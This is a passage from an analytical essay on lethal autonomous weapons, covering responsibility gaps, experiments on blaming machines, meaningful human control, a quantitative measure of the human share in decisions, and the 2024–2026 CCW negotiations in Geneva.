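Some philosophers accept that in such a case nobody is responsible. According to Oimann, Sebastian Köhler compares AI systems to police dogs and racehorses. If a trained dog hurts someone although its handler took every proper precaution, we call it an accident. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make the same point about weapons using the example of a bridge. Engineers must build it to an agreed level of reliability, and they are to blame if it falls short. But if a once-in-a-century storm destroys a bridge that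 nobody was required to make storm-proof, the deaths may be no one's fault.

Peter Königs argued in 2022 that those who fear responsibility gaps need to say more about when gaps occur and why they are bad. He tries to dispel the worries that gaps would have harmful consequences and that they would violate *jus in bello*, which is Sparrow's first premise.

The comparison with accidents works well for a weapon that misidentifies people at a low rate which the army measured beforehand. It also shifts some of the responsibility to whoever chose the acceptable rate, who can be asked to defend it. The comparison fits Sparrow's aircraft badly because the aircraft, unlike a storm, notices that men have surrendered and kills them for a reason. Himmelreich builds this difference into his definition of a responsibility gap, which requires an agent that can form beliefs and make decisions but cannot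 itself be responsible. Because animals would also qualify, he hesitates to call such gaps bad in themselves.

Oimann offers another reply, taken from John Danaher. People want to punish someone when they see a serious wrong, but robots may increasingly leave them with no one suitable to punish, which Danaher calls a retribution gap. Calling the death an accident does not remove that desire. Calling it an accident may still be honest, since wanting to punish someone does not make anyone guilty.

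Because Gerdes appeals to dignity, she cannot easily accept that nobody is responsible for what the weapon does. But human soldiers also kill civilians through honest mistakes. If those deaths do not violate the victims' dignity, she needs to explain why similar deaths caused by a machine would.

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller also compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers when he discusses the accountability gap. Marta Bo explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that convicting someone of an unlawful attack requires some form of intent or knowledge. A soldier who kills civilians by an honest mistake therefore commits no war crime. Heller sees no difference when an autonomous weapon makes the mistake. He thinks the gaps that come with autonomous weapons should concern us only if they are "larger than the ones that currently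 exist" with human soldiers alone.

*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, grants that human decision-making has limits but rejects framing the issue as a contest between humans and machines. It treats the weapons as socio-technical systems. Oimann and Salatino similarly describe them as combinations of hardware, software and the many people who develop, operate and use them. On this view, a state that deploys LAWS replaces a fallible soldier with a fallible machine and also moves decisions to people who may be far from the attack and may make those decisions months before it. A court would have to examine what each of them knew.

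Heller's comparison is convincing for honest mistakes. If a weapon made fewer of them than soldiers do, there might be fewer deaths for which no one could be convicted. The comparison fails for deliberate killings like the one in Sparrow's example. A court could convict a human pilot who did this, but if a machine did it and nobody had intended it or been reckless, there would be no one to convict. The gap would be larger for such attacks, though no existing weapon is known to be capable of them.

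### What people say about Sparrow's example

Kneer and Christen presented Sparrow's example to participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. According to Oimann and Salatino, the experiment compared a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon with one committed by a human pilot, and participants judged how responsible those involved were. Participants in all three countries were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible.

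Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible whether he had sent a machine or a human pilot, while Americans and Germans held him significantly more responsible when he had sent a machine. Yet a commander who sent a machine still received less blame than a human pilot who carried out the attack. Participants therefore did not transfer all of the pilot's responsibility to the commander when a machine replaced the pilot.

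That result is close to what Sparrow would predict, but he says nobody can bear the missing part of the responsibility, while the participants were willing to assign some of it to the machine. A few philosophers agree with the participants. Daniel Tigard, whom Oimann quotes, suggests that we could sanction a system by restricting what it may do or by rewriting its code. But engineers also restrict or reprogram faulty lifts, and no one considers that punishment.

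The experiment does not show whether the participants were right. The fact that many people will blame a machine is not evidence that it understood what it did, and people may attribute a mind to anything that seems to act by itself. But the findings are evidence against the claim that ordinary people find it absurd to hold a machine responsible. They also suggest a practical danger, because the public might be more willing than philosophers expect to believe an army that blamed its software.

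In other experiments, which Oimann and Salatino describe, Emilie Caspar and colleagues found that people rated themselves as more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a human. But studies of human hierarchies found that both those who give orders and those who receive them feel less strongly that they caused what happens. Researchers measure this feeling indirectly, by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its result, which seems shorter when they feel that they caused the result. Oimann and Salatino fear that commanders of machines could lose this feeling too. They do not conclude that such commanders would be innocent, since we already hold officers responsible for what their soldiers do, however little responsibility the officers feel.

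## Meaningful human control and the case for a ban

Many people on both sides of the dispute over blame advise armies to keep humans in control of the weapons. Governments and campaigners call this meaningful human control. People have it if they know enough about an attack, and have enough influence over it, for the decision to count as theirs. There is still disagreement about how much knowledge and influence that takes.

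### What the phrase could require

The British group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, arguing that international law should require such control over each individual attack. Several governments with little interest in a ban took up the idea, which also let them avoid arguing about when a weapon becomes autonomous. The British Ministry of Defence had reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand their commanders' intent, which no weapon then did. The American definition covers any weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, which arguably includes landmines.

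The phrase "meaningful human control" may not bind any government if each can interpret it to suit itself. *Command Responsibility* (2021) warns that the United States might take it to require measures that carry out a commander's intent and preserve human judgment over the use of force, while governments more hesitant about LAWS might take it to require direct control of everything the weapon does.

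Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposes basing both the definition of these weapons and the rules for them on a more concrete idea, the target profile. This is the pattern of sensor readings that sets the weapon off, such as a weight on a mine or the signal from a radar station. One could then ask whether the commander knows what else fits the profile, since software that looks for the heat and outline of a tank might also pick out a bulldozer.

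The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the best-known theoretical account in 2018. They set two conditions:

1. The whole system of people and machines must respond to the moral reasons that people have in the situation. If a school bus drives into the target area, that has to make a difference to what the weapon does.
2. Its actions must trace back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it.

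Neither condition requires anyone to approve each target, so a weapon with no one in the loop could in principle meet both. A weapon could also fail the second condition with someone in the loop, if that person approved targets on a screen without understanding how the software had found them.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini doubt that one level of control can suit every weapon. They argue that people must always be able to act as a fail-safe when the machine goes wrong, must be accountable for breaches of the law, and must make the decision to kill as moral agents. How much control this requires depends on the weapon and its use. Iron Dome shoots at rockets, and diplomats have hardly objected to its autonomy. The Israeli Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, and civilians may wander into the area in that time. Because nobody can predict such weapons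 well, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a high level of control by default and allow less only where states had agreed on an exception for a particular weapon and use.

### Whether control closes the gap

Sparrow's aircraft, which recognises that soldiers have surrendered and bombs them anyway, fails the first of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. Surrender is a decisive moral reason not to attack, and the aircraft does not respond to it as it should. An army legally required to keep meaningful human control could not use such a machine, and anyone who deployed it knowing of this flaw would be to blame for breaking the rule. The requirement avoids the responsibility gap here by keeping the weapon out of service, but it does not settle who would be responsible if an army had tested the aircraft properly and reasonably believed that it would not attack soldiers who had surrendered.

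A weapon could also meet both conditions and still kill the wrong person through an ordinary mistake. Somebody would then owe the victim's family an explanation, though usually nobody would deserve punishment.

The law also creates a timing problem. Attackers must verify that a target is lawful, and Sari (2026) divides this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding its legal significance, and identifying the individual target. The duty concerns the actual person or object attacked. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the verification when the weapon is activated if it has yet to find its target.

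This is relevant to the cases Himmelreich uses to defend the commander's control. An officer can check a particular compound before sending a weapon there, but an officer who sends a weapon to patrol a region cannot check a target that nobody has identified. That officer must either leave part of the checking to the machine or have someone check the target before the weapon fires. The officer may have enough control to answer for the risk without having done everything the law requires.

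### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer base their estimate of the human share on entropy, a measure of how uncertain something is. Let Z be the outcome, such as whether the weapon attacks, and let Y stand for what the automated part of the system has sensed and concluded. In its simplest form, the human share is

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. If the machine's verdict always settles the outcome, nothing remains and the human share is zero. If the verdict reveals nothing about the outcome, the share is one.

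In an invented example, software examines 200 vehicles and labels 100 of them hostile. An operator has the final say on every vehicle and overrules the software on five in each group, so the weapon attacks 95 of the vehicles labelled hostile and five of the others. It attacks half of the vehicles, which makes H(Z) exactly one bit, the uncertainty in a coin toss. Someone who knows the software's label can predict the outcome 95 times in 100, so about 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain and the human share is 29%. If the operator overrules the software on only one vehicle in each group, the human share falls to about 8%, even though the operator still approves every attack.

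Douer and Meyer apply the model to a basic weapon that detects, classifies and engages targets automatically but needs some human involvement before it attacks. Such a weapon complied with American and British policy when they wrote. They call broad policies of keeping humans in the loop "misleading" because the human share in such systems is often low.

A low share shows that the operator rarely changes the outcome. This may be because the operator approves the software's output without checking it, or only because the software is accurate. An operator who inspected every vehicle independently, and agreed with the software because it was nearly always right, would score close to zero. An operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin for each vehicle would score 100%, although we would plainly prefer the first operator.

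The share is also an average over future events, whereas a court or a grieving family asks about one attack. Douer and Meyer discuss another measure that looks back at a single event. It scores a person's responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's choice to decide the outcome. Suppose the operator with the 8% share approves an attack on a vehicle that turns out to be full of civilians. A veto would have saved them, so N is zero and the operator scores 1. Douer and Meyer set this measure aside because it ignores probability and cannot help a designer compare systems, but it is more relevant to the responsibility gap than the share is.

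Their model also assumes that observers know the characteristics of both the person and the machine, and that the probabilities stay the same over time. The second assumption would fail if an enemy learned to disguise vehicles. The model also leaves out time, though an operator with ten seconds to decide may behave quite differently from one with ten minutes. Douer and Meyer advise caution where the assumptions fail. The model is most useful before anyone builds the weapon, when a designer can still give the operator a second source of information.

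### Control in weapons already in use

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, where Gerdes also works, has studied how human control has changed in practice. In 2021, she and Tom Watts examined air defence systems, many of them decades old. Their cases include the American Patriot batteries that shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified both aircraft as missiles, and its operators did not prevent the attacks.

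Bode and Watts argue that operators of such systems often cannot question the software's conclusions because they have too little time and don't know enough about how it reached them. They also argue that armies have used the systems for so long that they now treat this reduced role as normal. If they are right, governments may agree to require human control and then cite existing practice as proof that they already have it.

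Accidents are not a representative sample of how air defences perform, and these systems mostly fire at aircraft and missiles. Still, air defence should be one of the easier settings for keeping control, because the operators are trained, the sky holds fewer civilians than a city, and it is clear who commands the battery. Users would find it harder to control LAWS that search for individual people on the ground.

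### Arguments for and against a ban

The responsibility-gap argument gives little support to a ban on the weapons that exist now. Sparrow wrote about machines that really choose, and he accepted that commanders can answer for simpler ones. Supporters of a ban on simpler LAWS need to show that commanders cannot fairly answer for them either, or rely on a different argument.

One candidate is Sparrow's 2016 argument that autonomous weapons disrespect the enemy. It covers more weapons because his later definition no longer requires a weapon to have beliefs and desires. A weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose targets without oversight and is complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, its users remain somewhat unsure whom it will attack and why. Sparrow draws on Thomas Nagel's view that soldiers must treat even an enemy they are trying to kill as a person. When a machine picks the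 target, no one has considered whether that particular person should be killed.

Artillery crews often don't consider this either, since they fire at a map reference. Sparrow can reply that the crews at least decide to attack whoever is there, but an officer who sends a LAWS into a trench makes the same decision. The argument is stronger against a weapon that searches for targets over a wide area for days, because the officer's decision has less and less to do with any particular victim.

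On the other side, Arkin argues that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect its own life, so its builders can program it to hold fire until the target is identified with more certainty. It also would not act out of anger, as a soldier might after a friend's death. He cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of soldiers and Marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. If robots could do better, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

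Arkin acknowledged that his claim is conditional. He described the remaining problems as daunting, above all target recognition, and did not assume that the project would succeed. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that even a machine with a better average record may fail where a person would not. Researchers have tricked image-recognition software into identifying a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle. Recognition has improved much since then, but the objection doesn't depend on those examples. Machines and people make different mistakes, so a machine with a person who can stop it may be the safest arrangement. This answers Arkin only when the person has time to act, and Bode's evidence suggests that people often lack that time.

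The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus makes a different point against a ban, which is that moral repugnance at software choosing who dies does not by itself justify a legal prohibition. A treaty has to define what it forbids, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether a drone's software can attack without approval. States that complied might also be at a disadvantage against states that cheated. These problems are serious, but they do not make prohibition hopeless. In 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before armies had adopted them widely.

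*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the legal duty to tell soldiers from civilians limits when, where and how armies may use autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. This reading of the principle seems right, since a weapon that attacks only warships in the open ocean endangers few civilians. But it does not answer the moral arguments for a ban, because Sparrow thinks that even enemy soldiers are owed respect.

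In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended a narrower ban, covering only those autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target humans directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, which would include a tank but not a house that fighters had moved into. The proposal would prohibit a drone that targets soldiers, but not necessarily one that targets tanks, even if the tanks' crews die. It fits the argument from respect better than a ban on all autonomous weapons would, though it would also rule out the careful anti-personnel robot that Arkin hopes for.

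### The talks in Geneva

Governments negotiate over these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch met for a total of 30 days to work out the elements of a possible agreement. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged the parties, in *Resolution 80/57*, to complete this work "with a view to future negotiations".

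Responsibility was one of the points in dispute. Russia and the United States, among others, said existing law was enough. According to Al-Monitor (2026), In den Bosch told reporters that other governments wanted new rules to bridge "supposed accountability gaps", since the laws of war place obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. A week later, In den Bosch listed its contents at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include a requirement for human judgement and control to ensure that the weapons comply with the law, an account of how people are to exercise both, and measures on responsibility and accountability. The March draft had stated that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, which Stop Killer Robots' *Box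 V* (2026) welcomed. Such a statement would not by itself meet Gerdes's demand, because a chain of command can satisfy it without any one person having to answer to the victims.

The wording on control loosened in the final months. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the later phrase, "control and human judgement", "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (2026) reported that language on human control had dropped out, and Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

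Before the adoption, the delegate of Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law, according to a United Nations transcript. The delegate added that the references do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On this reading, the weapon may act autonomously within limits that a person authorised beforehand. Russia also called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. So governments that oppose new rules can accept the phrase "human control" without changing what they do.

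The report describes LAWS more exactly, as systems that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. This can include a drone that kills people by attacking their tank. In den Bosch explained that a system can fall outside this description if officers pick out a particular enemy formation, but stays within it if they specify only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack. This is close to Sari's distinction between a target that someone has picked out and one that nobody has.

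Sari finds other parts of the description too loose. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), he notes that it covers any combination of weapons and components "operating together". In a network, a sensor may find the target, a computer may confirm it and another machine may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Nobody could then say in advance exactly which parts make up the weapon, which would make it harder to say in advance who is responsible for it.

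Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations at the review conference in November. The News International reported in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

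On 21 November, governments at the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be legally binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Less than two weeks later, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), the ICRC renewed the call for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.
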